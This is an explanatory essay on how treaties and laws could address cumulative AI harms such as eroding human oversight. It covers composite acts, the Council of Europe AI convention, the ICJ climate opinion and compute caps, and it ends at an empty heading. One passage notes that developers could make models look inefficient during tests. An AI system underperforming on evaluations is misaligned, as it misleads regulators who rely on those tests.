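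The right-hand column contains numerical limits on totals and broad duties on states, such as the duty of due diligence that international courts have applied to pollution. Laws of these kinds can cover harm that no single act causes, but officials need a measure of the total to apply them, and few such measures exist for human influence.

### The same duty drafted twice

Oversight erosion is a useful test because an inspector can measure part of it. A treaty's drafters might begin with a rule:

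> Each state must send an inspector to every hospital where AI recommends doses, to plant 50 wrong doses a year among the recommendations. If staff catch fewer than 45, the hospital must stop using the tool until its staff pass another test.

Or they might write a standard:

> Each state must take appropriate measures to ensure that people who oversee AI systems can still find and correct the systems' mistakes.

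A hospital or government that wanted to avoid the cost of proper checking would try different things under each.

| Attempt to avoid the duty | Under the rule | Under the standard |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital relabels the AI's recommendations as "reference information" | Probably works | Fails, if someone challenges it |
| Staff check carefully only while the inspector is there | Works, unless the tests are secret | Fails, if someone can prove it |
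| A ministry says it cannot afford more reviewers | Fails | May work, since "appropriate" can depend on budgets |
| A ministry points to an existing training course | Fails | May work |

The loopholes in the rule are mostly open to hospitals, whereas those in the standard are mostly open to governments, which are the parties making the promise in a treaty. A hospital that exploits a gap in the rule breaks the spirit of a duty its government has accepted, and the government can close the gap domestically. But if a government claims that a training course is an appropriate measure under the standard, another state cannot easily show that it is wrong.

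The rule is also less precise than it appears. A hospital whose staff catch 90% of errors would still fail nearly four tests in ten by chance, missing more than five errors out of 50. Drafters would therefore have to allow retests. But staff who catch only 80% would pass about one test in twenty, so a hospital that could retake the test every week would have an even chance of passing within about 14 weeks. A larger sample would distinguish the two hospitals more reliably, and a limit on retests would help, but each change would make the rule longer and harder to write.

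Neither draft covers a national decline that leaves every hospital just above the threshold. If staff across a country caught 98% of planted errors in the first year and 91% in the tenth, most hospitals might still pass. The drafters could add to the rule that the national share must not fall below its first-year level, and add words such as "in the country as a whole" to the standard. They would also need to keep the test for each hospital, since a good national average could hide a dangerous ward.

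### Precise steps towards a general aim

The drafters could use both, stating the aim as a standard and attaching procedural rules to it. Each state would promise to keep human oversight effective. It would also have to test a random sample of 100 hospitals every year, publish the combined result by 31 March, and send the other states a plan within six months if the result fell two years in a row.

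Everyone could see whether a government had missed the March reporting deadline, even if they disagreed about what "effective" meant. The procedure would also make it easy to set the unit of assessment, because the drafters would only have to say what the report must count. Under the EU's code of practice, each company assesses its own model and nobody adds up the risks across companies. Requiring governments to report national totals could fill part of that gap without telling any company what to do.

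The weakness is that a state could follow every step while oversight collapsed. It could publish results of 90%, then 70%, then 40%, each with a plan attached, and never miss a deadline. Its parliament and neighbours would have good evidence of the decline, which they would not have had under the bare standard, but the treaty would not require the state's plans to work.

The numbers would also go out of date. If hospitals began using a second AI tool to find errors, a high score might show only that the second tool worked. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and recommends that lawmakers provide a way to revise the numbers and, if necessary, replace the metrics. A scheduled review every two or three years would allow this, although each review would also give governments a chance to weaken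 the test.

### Framework conventions

Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, describe a framework convention as a treaty under which states first accept loosely specified obligations and later make them specific in additional agreements called protocols. The alternative is a series of separate treaties on isolated issues, with no process for continuing the work. The best-known successful framework convention is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer. It contained no limits on ozone-destroying chemicals, but states added them two years later in the Montreal Protocol.

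Kaplow's costs show when it is worth waiting to write a rule. Writing a rule costs 100, so if there is an even chance that a rule written today will soon need a complete rewrite, the cost is 150 on average. A framework now and a protocol later cost 20 and 100, or 120 in total. Until the protocol arrives, however, each use costs 5 under the framework instead of 1 under a rule, so the framework is cheaper only if it is used no more than seven times. For a technology in daily use, a short delay cancels the saving, and states may never agree on the protocol.

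*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* proposes such a treaty. To limit the delay, it recommends developing the framework quickly, alongside protocols on the most urgent issues, including one on risks to global public safety and security. The treaty's general part would cover how to share benefits, reduce global risks and make legitimate decisions about humanity's future. A protocol on diffuse harm could fit under any of these headings, but it would have to compete with problems that look more urgent.

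### The Council of Europe's AI convention

States have negotiated one framework convention on AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the European Union, opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. A preparatory committee had favoured a framework because detailed duties might be premature, states would accept general duties more readily, and rigid rules might obstruct innovation.

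The central duty in the Council of Europe's (2024) treaty is Article 16, which requires each state to "adopt or maintain measures" to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks of AI systems to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures must account for the severity and probability of harm, continue throughout a system's life, and include monitoring and documentation. Each state must also assess whether it needs to ban uses it considers incompatible with those values. Because each government decides where to draw red lines, two countries could examine the same surveillance tool, reach opposite conclusions and both comply.

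Parts of the treaty address more than single AI systems. Article 5 requires measures that seek to protect people's access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely, and the preamble encourages states to consider effects on employment. In an explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) tells governments to consider the broader context, including imbalances of power that could widen inequality, and mentions possible damage to trust between citizens and government. A government could cite these passages as grounds for studying the gradual loss of human influence. But much of Article 16 concerns the intended use, life cycle and testing of AI systems, and the treaty does not specify a unit of assessment, so a government could equally assess one system at a time and claim to have met its obligations.

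The words "adopt or maintain" also make it easy for a state to claim compliance. According to the explanatory report, states may rely on existing laws, and the measures may include guidance that is not legally binding. A government could therefore argue that it had met its obligations from the first day without changing anything.

Several exemptions remove whole areas that matter for diffuse harm:

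- **Defence** is outside the treaty, so it would not apply to the general who replaces his staff with AI a few posts at a time.
- **National security** activities are exempt if the state chooses, though they must still respect international law and democratic institutions.
- **Research** on systems that are not yet available for use is mostly exempt, which would probably cover much of the work that Claude leads inside Anthropic.
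- **Private companies** come under the treaty's principles only if they act for a public authority or if the state decides to apply those principles to them. Otherwise the state must take "other appropriate measures".

The first published draft, in June 2022, covered public and private actors alike, but negotiators dropped this equal coverage in 2023. The declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie en de mensenrechten* show how widely the remaining options differ. The EU will apply the treaty's principles to companies through its AI Act, while Ukraine promises only "other appropriate measures". A state may change its declaration at any time. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, considers the treaty's flexible principles a strength but expects the exemptions to limit its effect.

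The procedural duties are firmer. Each state must report on its implementation within two years of joining and periodically after that, and must have an independent body to oversee compliance. The members' Conference of the Parties can recommend interpretations and consider additions to the treaty. It cannot punish anyone, and states settle disputes by negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose. But the Conference decides the format of the reports, so it could still do a great deal about diffuse harm by asking for national totals.

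The Council of Europe's treaty is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from the organisation's member states. Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reported on 25 September that the EU, which ratified in May, was still the only signatory to have done so. Even if four more had ratified that day, the treaty would not have entered into force until 1 January 2027.

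Two years is not unusually slow. The Council of Europe's convention on cybercrime also required five ratifications, and took from November 2001 to July 2004 to enter into force. Signing also has some legal effect, because a signatory must not defeat a treaty's object and purpose while it is deciding whether to ratify.

The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, whose analysis Portfolio reports, calls the treaty "expressive hard law", meaning that it is binding in form but for now mainly lets governments show support for human rights in AI. Portfolio suggests a practical and a political reason for the delay in ratifying it. The practical reason is that ratification can require a vote in parliament and a review of national law. The political reason is that once the treaty is in force, the Conference will begin to interpret it and build shared expectations, which could limit governments' choices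 at home while their competitors remain free of such limits. The EU had less to fear from this because it already had its own detailed AI law.

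## Composite acts and responsibility for cumulative harm in law

A treaty might require each state to keep human oversight effective nationwide. If one state let oversight decline through hundreds of decisions that each looked harmless, a court would have to decide whether and when that state had broken the treaty. International law already has a rule for wrongs that build up act by act, but it applies only if an obligation defines the acts, taken together, as a wrong.

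### When a series of acts becomes a breach

The rule on composite acts is Article 15 of the *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), written by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. Courts often rely on the articles, although states have never turned them into a treaty.

Article 15 concerns composite acts, which are series of actions or omissions that an obligation defines as wrongful in aggregate. The breach occurs when the state has done enough to complete the wrong, even if more acts follow. The breach then extends back to the first act in the series and lasts as long as the state keeps repeating such acts in violation of the obligation.

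Suppose a trade agreement forbids systematic discrimination against a neighbour's lorries, and a tribunal decides that 30 needless delays amount to a system. Customs officers hold up one lorry a week from 1 January. The breach occurs with the thirtieth lorry, in late July, but the state is then responsible for the whole period since January. In the spring, nobody could have known whether the first delay would be part of a breach. Without this backdating, the state would not be responsible for the first 29 delays, and the Commission explains that the prohibition would be less effective.

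The Commission's examples of composite acts are genocide, apartheid, crimes against humanity, systematic racial discrimination and systematic discrimination that a trade agreement prohibits. It adds that every act in a series may also be wrongful under another obligation, as the killings in a genocide generally are. This implies that a composite breach could, in principle, consist entirely of acts that would be lawful alone.

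### Article 15 creates no duty

Article 15 cannot be applied until another rule defines the obligation. The Commission's articles cover the consequences of breaking an obligation, and they leave the content of obligations to treaties and customary law (the unwritten rules that states follow because they accept them as binding). Even the number of acts needed for a composite breach depends on the wording and purpose of the obligation.

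Article 15 can apply to a gradual loss of human influence only if another obligation already makes the cumulative loss wrongful. That obligation's drafters must therefore have chosen to assess the loss as a whole.

Existing composite obligations also tend to involve deliberate policies. Genocide requires intent to destroy a group, and the Commission says it implies a systematic policy or practice. A ministry that replaces its staff with AI a few at a time to save money has no comparable purpose. Drafters of a new obligation could leave intent out, since Article 15 does not require it.

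Lawyers distinguish composite acts from several other patterns that can look similar.

| Pattern | Example | How long the breach lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Completed act with lasting effects | Torture that leaves the victim in pain for years | Until the torture stops |
| Continuing breach | Unlawful detention of a foreign official | From the arrest to the release |
| Repeated separate breaches | Ill-treatment of many detainees | Each breach has its own dates |
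| Composite act | Apartheid | From the first act in the series |

The difference between the last two rows matters most for cumulative harm. In a case the European Court of Human Rights decided in 1978, Ireland complained that the United Kingdom had a practice of ill-treating detainees in Northern Ireland. The court held that a practice was an accumulation of similar breaches and not a separate violation. Alleging a practice still helped Ireland, because it could challenge the whole pattern before each incident had gone through the British courts. But if the treatment of each detainee had been lawful, Ireland would have had no case, however many detainees there were.

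A series of acts can also serve purely as evidence. If an official rejects one applicant from an ethnic minority, the decision may look innocent, but 50 similar rejections could show that the first was discriminatory. In that case, the first rejection was already wrongful when the official made it, and the later ones only help to prove it.

### Harm that several states cause

Article 15 concerns a series of acts by one state. Under Article 47, when several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, an injured state may hold each responsible. The injured state cannot recover more than its total loss, and a state that pays may be able to claim a contribution from the others.

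Nauru used a similar approach against Australia, which had administered the island on behalf of itself, Britain and New Zealand. Australia argued that Nauru could not sue it alone. The International Court of Justice disagreed in 1992, but did not decide whether Australia would have to pay for all the damage or only part. The two countries then settled. Australia agreed to pay the full claim in instalments, and Britain and New Zealand later contributed.

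Article 47 applies only when several states share responsibility for a single wrongful act, such as an operation they carried out together. Diffuse harm is usually more like the Commission's example of several states that each discharge pollutants into the same river. Each state is responsible for its own conduct under its own obligations. If every state stays within its legal limit, none is responsible, even if the combined pollution kills the fish.

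A state that breaks its own duty is not excused because another state contributed to the harm. In 1946, British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. Yugoslavia had apparently laid them, but the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it knew or should have known about the mines and gave no warning. Similarly, a state that had promised to keep its hospitals able to work without AI could not defend itself by pointing out that every other state had also let its hospitals become dependent on AI.

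### What the climate opinion adds

Greenhouse gases are perhaps the clearest case of diffuse harm, since no single power station causes a measurable part of a heatwave. In 2023, the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what international law requires states to do about climate change. The court's answer, *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025), is an advisory opinion, so it doesn't bind states as a judgment would, but governments and other courts take such opinions seriously.

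The Court began with a customary duty to prevent significant harm to the environment. The duty originated in the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, over fumes from a Canadian smelter that damaged land in the United States. The Court held that the duty also applies to climate change, even though greenhouse gases come from billions of sources rather than one smelter harming one group of victims. It accepted that the risk comes from "the sum of all activities" that emit these gases over time. A state may have to act on emissions that are insignificant in isolation, and it must assess the possible cumulative effects of activities under its control.

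States must meet this duty with due diligence. They don't have to guarantee that no harm will occur, but they must use all the means at their disposal to prevent it. The Court described what this involves:

- **Rules that work:** a state needs laws covering both public bodies and private companies, and it must monitor and enforce them.
- **Evidence:** it must look for scientific information about the risk. The more probable and serious the harm, the more it has to do.
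- **Precaution:** it cannot put off action merely because the science is uncertain.
- **Capacity:** a rich state must do more than a poor one, though limited means do not excuse undue delay.
- **Assessment:** it may use general procedures to assess many kinds of activity together, but it should also assess particularly significant projects individually.

General procedures are useful for addressing cumulative harm because they let a government study a whole sector. A health ministry that followed this model would examine the combined effects of its hospitals' AI tools, as well as whether each tool was safe.

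### Attribution and causation

Some governments had argued that nobody can attribute climate change to particular states. The International Court of Justice replied that the wrongful act is a state's breach of its duties, for example by failing to regulate private emitters, and not the emissions themselves. Since that failure is the state's own, a court doesn't need to treat an oil company's conduct as the government's. Applied to AI, this reasoning would let a court examine a government's failure to regulate thousands of employers without deciding which employer caused the harm.

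The Court also said that a state can breach its duty whether or not anyone proves that the breach caused damage. But an injured state that wants compensation has to show "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and its loss. The Court rejected both the position of some governments that this was impossible for climate change and the position of others that courts should presume it.

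Suppose a flood damages an island state. The island state would first have to show that climate change contributed to the flood, which scientists can often help establish. It would then have to show how much of the damage came from a particular state's wrongful conduct. If that state was responsible for 2% of past emissions, and half of those came from its failure to regulate, its share might be 1% of the climate-related damage or something quite different. The Court gave no formula and left the question to individual cases.

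The Court also did not decide whether Article 15 applied. Some governments wanted to treat decades of inadequate climate policy as a composite act, or as a continuing breach, to establish when the breach occurred. The Court said this depends on the facts about a particular state, which were outside the scope of its opinion.

### How far the reasoning applies to AI

The opinion shows that having many contributors to a harm does not defeat a legal duty. It doesn't establish a duty for AI, because the duty the Court applied protects the environment. The Court could also rely on decades of climate science and on national emissions figures, which have no equivalent for the loss of human influence. The environmental duty also grew out of disputes between neighbouring states, whereas much of the harm from AI would stay within one country, as when a hospital's doctors lose the skills their patients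 need.

Human rights law is a more natural source of duties within a country. In the Sonntagsblatt interview *KI-Rechtsexpertin Silja Vöneky*, the German law professor argues that states must protect the right to life and other human rights as well as refrain from violating them, and so have a duty to reduce massive risks from AI even when the probability is low or unclear. She mainly discusses systems more intelligent than people, so her argument is harder to apply where no single moment brings a massive risk. She also notes that no treaty covers such systems, and that the law has not settled whether the company, the state or both would be liable for a disaster. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, likewise see technology leaders' warnings as a reason for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI.

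Even with a suitable duty, judges may hesitate to enforce much of it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *London Conference On International Law 2026* (2026) reports that judges of the European and Inter-American human rights courts discussed how to draw the line, in climate cases, between checking that a state has an adequate framework and judging the measures it has chosen. A court that checked only the framework might approve a government that had an AI strategy, a regulator and an annual report, even if its officials could no longer overrule their software.

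### Splitting projects to stay below a threshold

Domestic and regional laws more often add small acts together. Under EU law, governments must assess projects likely to have significant effects on the environment before approving them. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, projects on one list carry an inherent risk and in principle always need an assessment. For projects on a second list, each country may decide case by case or set thresholds, such as a minimum size.

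Thresholds save officials from assessing every small project, but they also allow developers to avoid an assessment by splitting up a large one. If peat extraction needs an assessment only above 50 hectares, a company that wants to dig up 120 hectares can apply to dig three areas of 40.

Ireland used size thresholds to decide which projects, including peat extraction and forestry, needed environmental assessment. The European Court of Justice ruled against Ireland in *Commission v Ireland*, case C-392/96 (*Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber)*, 1999). The court reasoned that if a country ignores cumulative effects, all projects of a certain type may escape assessment even though together they are likely to have significant effects. The environmental news site edie reported that the court also objected to using size alone because it did not account for a project's nature and location, and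 a small project can do serious damage in a sensitive place.

This reasoning also applies when no one is trying to evade the rules. Three unrelated farmers who each dig up 40 hectares of the same bog have not split a project, but they do as much damage as the company. *Environmental impact assessment of projects* (2022), a guide to the EU rulings, covers splitting and cumulative effects under a single heading. An equivalent rule for AI would stop a benefits agency from buying one large system as ten small ones to avoid an assessment. It would also make the agency count the systems that other agencies had already bought.

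Such rules are hard to apply because an official may be unable to tell whether a small project matters without the detailed study that the threshold was meant to avoid. More than 25 years after the judgment, Fieldfisher Ireland's *Report on Thresholds and Criteria in Respect of Projects* (2025) was still reviewing how Ireland should set these thresholds. The duty is also only to assess, so officials who learn that another peat works would help destroy a bog can record this and approve it anyway, unless some other law forbids it.

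The United States moved in the opposite direction in 2025. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, the Supreme Court considered a proposed railway of about 88 miles that would carry crude oil out of Utah. It held that the federal board approving the line did not have to study the effects of extra drilling at one end or extra refining at the other, because those were separate projects. It also told judges to defer heavily to agencies on the scope of such studies. The same year, the White House withdrew the general regulations that had required agencies to consider cumulative effects. Neither change required Congress to repeal the underlying 1970 law. A duty to consider cumulative effects can therefore shrink considerably without any change to its text, if the people applying it choose a smaller unit to assess.

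### One infringement made of many meetings

Under the EU competition law doctrine of a single and continuous infringement, the European Commission can treat a series of acts as one violation if they served an overall plan with a common aim. Suppose four cement companies hold 30 secret meetings over six years as part of such a plan, and the surviving notes of several meetings show nothing illegal. The Commission doesn't have to prove that each meeting was illegal, and the time limit for fining the companies starts only when the infringement ends.

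Under the European Court of Justice's ruling in *Commission v Anic Partecipazioni* (1999), a company can also be responsible for what the other participants did if it meant to contribute to the common aim and either knew about their conduct or could have foreseen it and was prepared to take the risk.

Those conditions protect companies from liability for strangers' behaviour, but they also exclude most diffuse harm. A thousand hospitals that buy similar AI tools without consulting one another have no common plan, and neither do the 100 firms in the earlier table. The doctrine fits much better when one body directs the whole series, as when a ministry runs a programme to automate its services.

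### Two hundred approvals

Suppose a country's courts and benefits offices have 200 review desks, where human reviewers hear appeals against official decisions. Each desk can handle 500 appeals a year. The justice ministry approves AI systems one at a time, and each replaces one desk. Every approval is lawful, because anyone who doesn't want AI to decide their appeal can ask for a human reviewer at one of the remaining desks. About 20,000 people a year do so.

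| Desks replaced by AI | Appeals that people can hear each year | Requests for a person that go unmet each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 0 |
| 100 | 50,000 | 0 |
| 160 | 20,000 | 0 |
| 161 | 19,500 | 500 |
| 180 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 200 | 0 | 20,000 |

The first 160 approvals keep nobody waiting. After that a queue forms, and after the last approval no appeal reaches a person.

A lawyer would first look for an obligation. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights entitles people to a fair hearing "within a reasonable time by an independent and impartial tribunal" in disputes over their civil rights, which include many welfare benefits. Each person holds this right separately, so each appellant who waits three years has a separate complaint. This makes it a case of repeated separate breaches, like the one Ireland brought.

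The ministry could also argue in its defence that the AI system is the tribunal and that it answered every appellant within seconds. Article 6 does not expressly require a tribunal to consist of people, since its drafters in 1950 had no reason to mention it. A court might well reject this defence, but the outcome is uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?*, observes that regulators have generally fitted AI into existing law as a tool, with final decisions and responsibility resting with humans. A law can be written on the assumption that a person will make the final decision without requiring the state to keep a person in that role.

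The obligation is therefore the weakest link. A treaty could supply one:

> A state breaches this article if its measures, taken together, leave too few people to hear every appellant who asks for a person.

The series then consists of the ministry's approvals, and attribution is simple because courts and benefits offices are part of the state. The result would be the same if each office had bought its own system. It would also be the same if the ministry had approved all 200 on the same afternoon, since the Commission allows the acts in a series to be simultaneous.

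The breach occurs with the 161st approval and extends back to the first. A minister who stopped at 160 would have breached nothing. If the treaty came into force after the 50th approval, the breach would still occur with the 161st but extend back only to the 51st. A court could still consider the first 50 as background.

It is less clear when the breach ends. The clause is probably better read as being breached every day that the ministry employs too few people. But the ministry might argue that it does nothing more after the last approval, so only the effects continue, as a victim's pain does after torture. Drafters could remove the doubt by adding that the breach lasts until the ministry employs enough people.

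### Acting before the 161st approval

By definition, a composite breach occurs only after enough acts have accumulated. By then, the ministry has already dismissed the staff of 161 desks, and some of them will have found other work or forgotten how to hear an appeal. A duty of due diligence would not necessarily help sooner, because under Article 14 of the Commission's articles, a state breaches an obligation to prevent an event when that event occurs.

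A separate duty to assess cumulative effects could apply much earlier. The International Court of Justice treats such procedural duties as distinct from the duty to take measures against the harm, so a state can breach one without breaching the other. If the treaty required the ministry to estimate the effect of its whole programme before starting it, the ministry could be in breach at the first approval, when 199 desks were still open. A competent estimate would need only the number of desks, how many appeals each could hear and how many people asked to deal with a person.

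Someone would still have to bring a case under the treaty, and other states lose nothing when a government automates its own appeals. Article 48 of the Articles on State Responsibility lets an uninjured state complain when another breaches a duty that protects a group's collective interest, and the International Court of Justice held in 2025 that states owe their climate duties to all other states. But a government that is automating its own benefits offices has little reason to complain when another does the same. Appellants have a stronger motive, so the treaty would work better if it let them go to court directly.

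Lawyers' own use of AI could gradually weaken such a duty. *Large language models and international law*, an article in a University of Chicago journal, warns that people may come to accept a model's account of the law even where lawyers working without AI would have reached a different result. Widespread reliance could bring the content of the law into line with the models' training data, and states might try to plant their preferred views in that data. The article presents this as a possibility for researchers to investigate and reports no case in which it has happened. In the example, officials in 50 countries might ask similar models whether an AI system can be a tribunal, and all be told confidently that it can. Courts consider how states apply a treaty when they interpret it, so those answers could eventually change what Article 6 requires without any government proposing an amendment.

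## Caps on total activity

In the example of the 200 review desks, a court would have to decide whether the ministry had left too few people to hear appeals. A treaty could settle this in advance by requiring the ministry to keep at least 40 desks staffed by people, just enough for everyone who asks for a human reviewer. The 161st approval would break that rule, and counting the desks would prove it.

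This rule is an aggregate cap, a numerical limit on the total amount of an activity, because keeping 40 desks for people leaves at most 160 for AI. It is as much a bright line as a ban on AI judges. The claim that no bright line can capture cumulative harm therefore holds only for limits on individual acts. But the desks are an easy case because one ministry controls them all, every desk does the same work, and the harm begins at a known number.

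### How the Montreal Protocol limits a total

The best-known international cap is the 1987 *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, which covers chemicals such as the CFCs once common in fridges and aerosol cans. No single leaking fridge does measurable damage to the ozone layer. The protocol has all the parts that a cap on AI computing power, or compute, would need.

| Part | Montreal Protocol | Possible cap on AI compute |
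|---|---|---|
| Countable unit | Kilograms of each chemical | Computing operations or chips |
| Weights | Damage each chemical does to ozone | Efficiency of the model, or importance of its use |
| Total | A past year's level, then a falling share of it | No agreed figure |
| Allocation | By past use, with more time for developing countries | By past use, by population or by auction |
| Monitoring | Yearly national reports, trade licences | Chip registers, data centre inspections |
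| Adjustment | A vote that binds every member | Similar, but much faster |
| Response to breach | A procedure agreed by the members | Perhaps loss of access to new chips |

The weights let officials add up amounts of different chemicals. CFC-11 has an ozone-depleting potential of 1, CFC-113 of 0.8 and CFC-115 of 0.6. A country that makes 100 tonnes of CFC-11, 50 of CFC-113 and 20 of CFC-115 has a weighted total of 100 + 40 + 12, or 152. If it makes 10 tonnes less CFC-11, it can make 12.5 tonnes more CFC-113 without changing the total. Halon-1301 has a weight of 10, but it belongs to a separate group with its own limit, so cutting CFCs does not allow a country to make more of it.

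The limits apply to countries, so opening another factory does not raise the permitted total. Each country must also limit its consumption, which the Protocol defines as production plus imports minus exports, so a country cannot comply by closing its factories and buying the same chemicals abroad. Countries may transfer production allowances to one another if their combined production stays within their combined limit.

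For the main CFCs, richer countries had to hold production and consumption near 1986 levels from 1989, cut them to 25% of those levels in 1994 and reach zero in 1996, with exceptions for essential uses. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kg per person could delay for ten years. A cap of zero is a ban, so the later rules on HFCs, a group of greenhouse gases, are a better model for capping useful activities. Most richer countries must cut their HFC use from 90% of a baseline in 2019 to 15% in 2036, and may stay at that level afterwards.

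Members review the limits at least every four years. They first try to agree on changes by consensus. If that fails, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, provided it includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others. The decision binds all members, including those who voted against it.

The Protocol sets no penalties and left its members to agree on a procedure for breaches. It is stricter with non-members. Members had to stop importing the main CFCs from them in 1990 and exporting to them in 1993, and agreed to restrict products that contained the chemicals, such as fridges. A non-member could avoid the bans by showing that it complied anyway. A manufacturer in a country that stayed outside was therefore free from the limits but lost most of its foreign customers.

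### The MIRI draft limits each training run

Calls for a "compute cap" on AI usually don't mean a cap on total activity. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) uses the phrase for a moratorium on dangerous AI development, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports that most treaty proposals set a threshold for the compute used in training. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which would prohibit training above a stated amount of compute, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations.

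One of the most detailed drafts comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to prevent the creation of superintelligence until developers can build it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ operations and any further training of an existing model above 10²³. Runs above 10²² would need approval. These limits apply to each training run, and none restricts the number of runs.

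The draft would also require owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues estimate that a cluster of exactly 16 would take about a week to reach 10²² operations. Every owner of a cluster that size could therefore train about 50 models a year without asking permission.

One article of the draft would let its governing council, initially the United States and China, limit the total number of AI chips made worldwide each year. The aim is to stop a country from stockpiling chips and then leaving the agreement to race to build superintelligence. The council would not have to use this power, and the draft doesn't specify a limit.

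These choices suit the draft's purpose, since a single superintelligent system could be catastrophic. They would do less to reduce a hospital's dependence on twenty ordinary tools, because people could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt would also help with mass unemployment, and it probably would if automating the jobs at risk required better models than those already available.

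Two arms control treaties illustrate the difference between limiting each act and limiting the total. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union from conducting underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, but not from conducting a hundred smaller ones. The 1991 START treaty limited each side to 6,000 deployed warheads. Once a country reached that number, it could deploy another only by removing one.

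### Capping the world's compute

Two proposals come closer to the START model. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) recommends a yearly limit on the computing operations that companies use to run AI for consumers. Companies would trade allowances, so a company that found a more efficient method could sell the allowances it no longer needed. The limit would not cover training because, according to the paper, a cap on all AI development would be harsh and unrealistic.

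*AI 2040: Plan A*, by the AI Futures Project, proposes capping the total production of compute and robots. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the team, and stress that the plan is not a prediction. Under the version quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, production could still grow fourfold each year. In 2032, the United States would have a limit of 80 million robots and chips equivalent to 5 billion H100s. Growth would be slower than the plan's forecast without a cap, but AI activity could still rise far above its present level.

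Compute is convenient to count because AI chips are expensive physical objects that few companies can make. Scher and colleagues note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and that the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print their finest details. An inspector could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre.

Home computers are harder to track. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Plan A leaves consumer hardware alone at first. If production seemed likely to roughly double, governments might have to cap these chips too or have manufacturers redesign them so they couldn't be used to train AI.

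### Efficiency erodes the cap

A company can do more with the same chips by improving its methods. If a model needs a third as many operations as the year before for the same result, a fixed cap on compute permits three times as much AI work after one year and 81 times as much after four. If efficiency rises sixfold each year, the same cap permits 1,296 times as much after four years. Researchers call compute adjusted for these improvements "effective compute".

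| Yearly gain in efficiency | Effective compute after four years | Yearly cut needed to keep it level | Share of the original cap left after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | about 10 times | 44% | about 10% |
| 3 times | 81 times | 67% | 1.2% |
| 6 times | 1,296 times | 83% | 0.08% |

The threefold rate, which Scher and colleagues also use, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues. They estimated that the compute needed to train a model to a given level halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That range corresponds to a yearly gain of 1.8 to 5.3 times. After four years, a fixed cap might permit 10 to nearly 800 times the original effective compute. The sixfold rate is just above the range, so it is better to treat it as a fast scenario than as a central estimate.

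Even the range may understate the uncertainty. The data end in 2023 and cover training, whereas how much a hospital relies on AI depends more on what it costs to run. Progress is also uneven. Ho and colleagues credit a single invention, the transformer design behind modern language models, with a 7.2-fold reduction in the compute needed for training. A regulator would have had to cut the cap by 86% to offset it.

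A cut of two-thirds in one year has a precedent, because the limit on CFCs fell by three-quarters between 1993 and 1994. But an AI cap would have to keep falling every year, and the Montreal Protocol's procedure would be too slow for that. A member must propose a change at least six months before the meeting that votes on it, and the decision normally takes effect six months after members are notified, so efficiency could triple before the new limit applied.

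The MIRI draft has a faster procedure. If delay would create a security risk, the head of its technical body could change the training thresholds immediately for up to 30 days, after which the council would have to approve the change. The same power could apply to a cap on total activity. Alternatively, a treaty could cut the cap automatically, such as by two-thirds each year, and let members vote to slow the cuts. If efficiency rose by a factor of only 1.8 a year, the permitted amount of AI work would fall by 40% in the first year, and companies would have a strong case for slower cuts.

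A treaty could also set the cap in effective compute, weighting each model's operations by its efficiency. If a new model did the same work as an old one with a third of the operations, each of its operations would count as three. Officials would have to test every important model, and developers would have a reason to make their models look inefficient during the tests.

Scher and colleagues would go further and prohibit research that greatly reduces the compute needed for advanced AI. They admit that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea, but argue that regulators would otherwise have to monitor ever smaller computers, eventually including people's own. A cap on total activity has the same problem. At the threefold annual rate, work that needs 81 chips now would need only one in four years, which would be much easier to hide.

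### Capping one model's share of a sector

A cap on market share is meant to limit correlated failure. Suppose no model may recommend more than 20% of the drug doses in a country's hospitals. At least five models would be needed to cover all the doses, and a fault in one would affect at most a fifth of them. The regulator still couldn't rely on brand names alone, because tools from different sellers can use the same model or make the same mistakes.

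A supplier can exceed a share cap without doing anything. If five suppliers each have 20% of the market and one goes bankrupt, the other four may each end up with 25%. The rule would have to give those four time to shed customers, or hospitals would lose their tools just when fewer alternatives were available.

This cap also doesn't limit the total use of AI. Five models with 20% each could recommend every dose in the country, with no doctor involved. The cap reduces the danger of one large failure but doesn't slow doctors' gradual loss of skill.

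### Capping the number of agents

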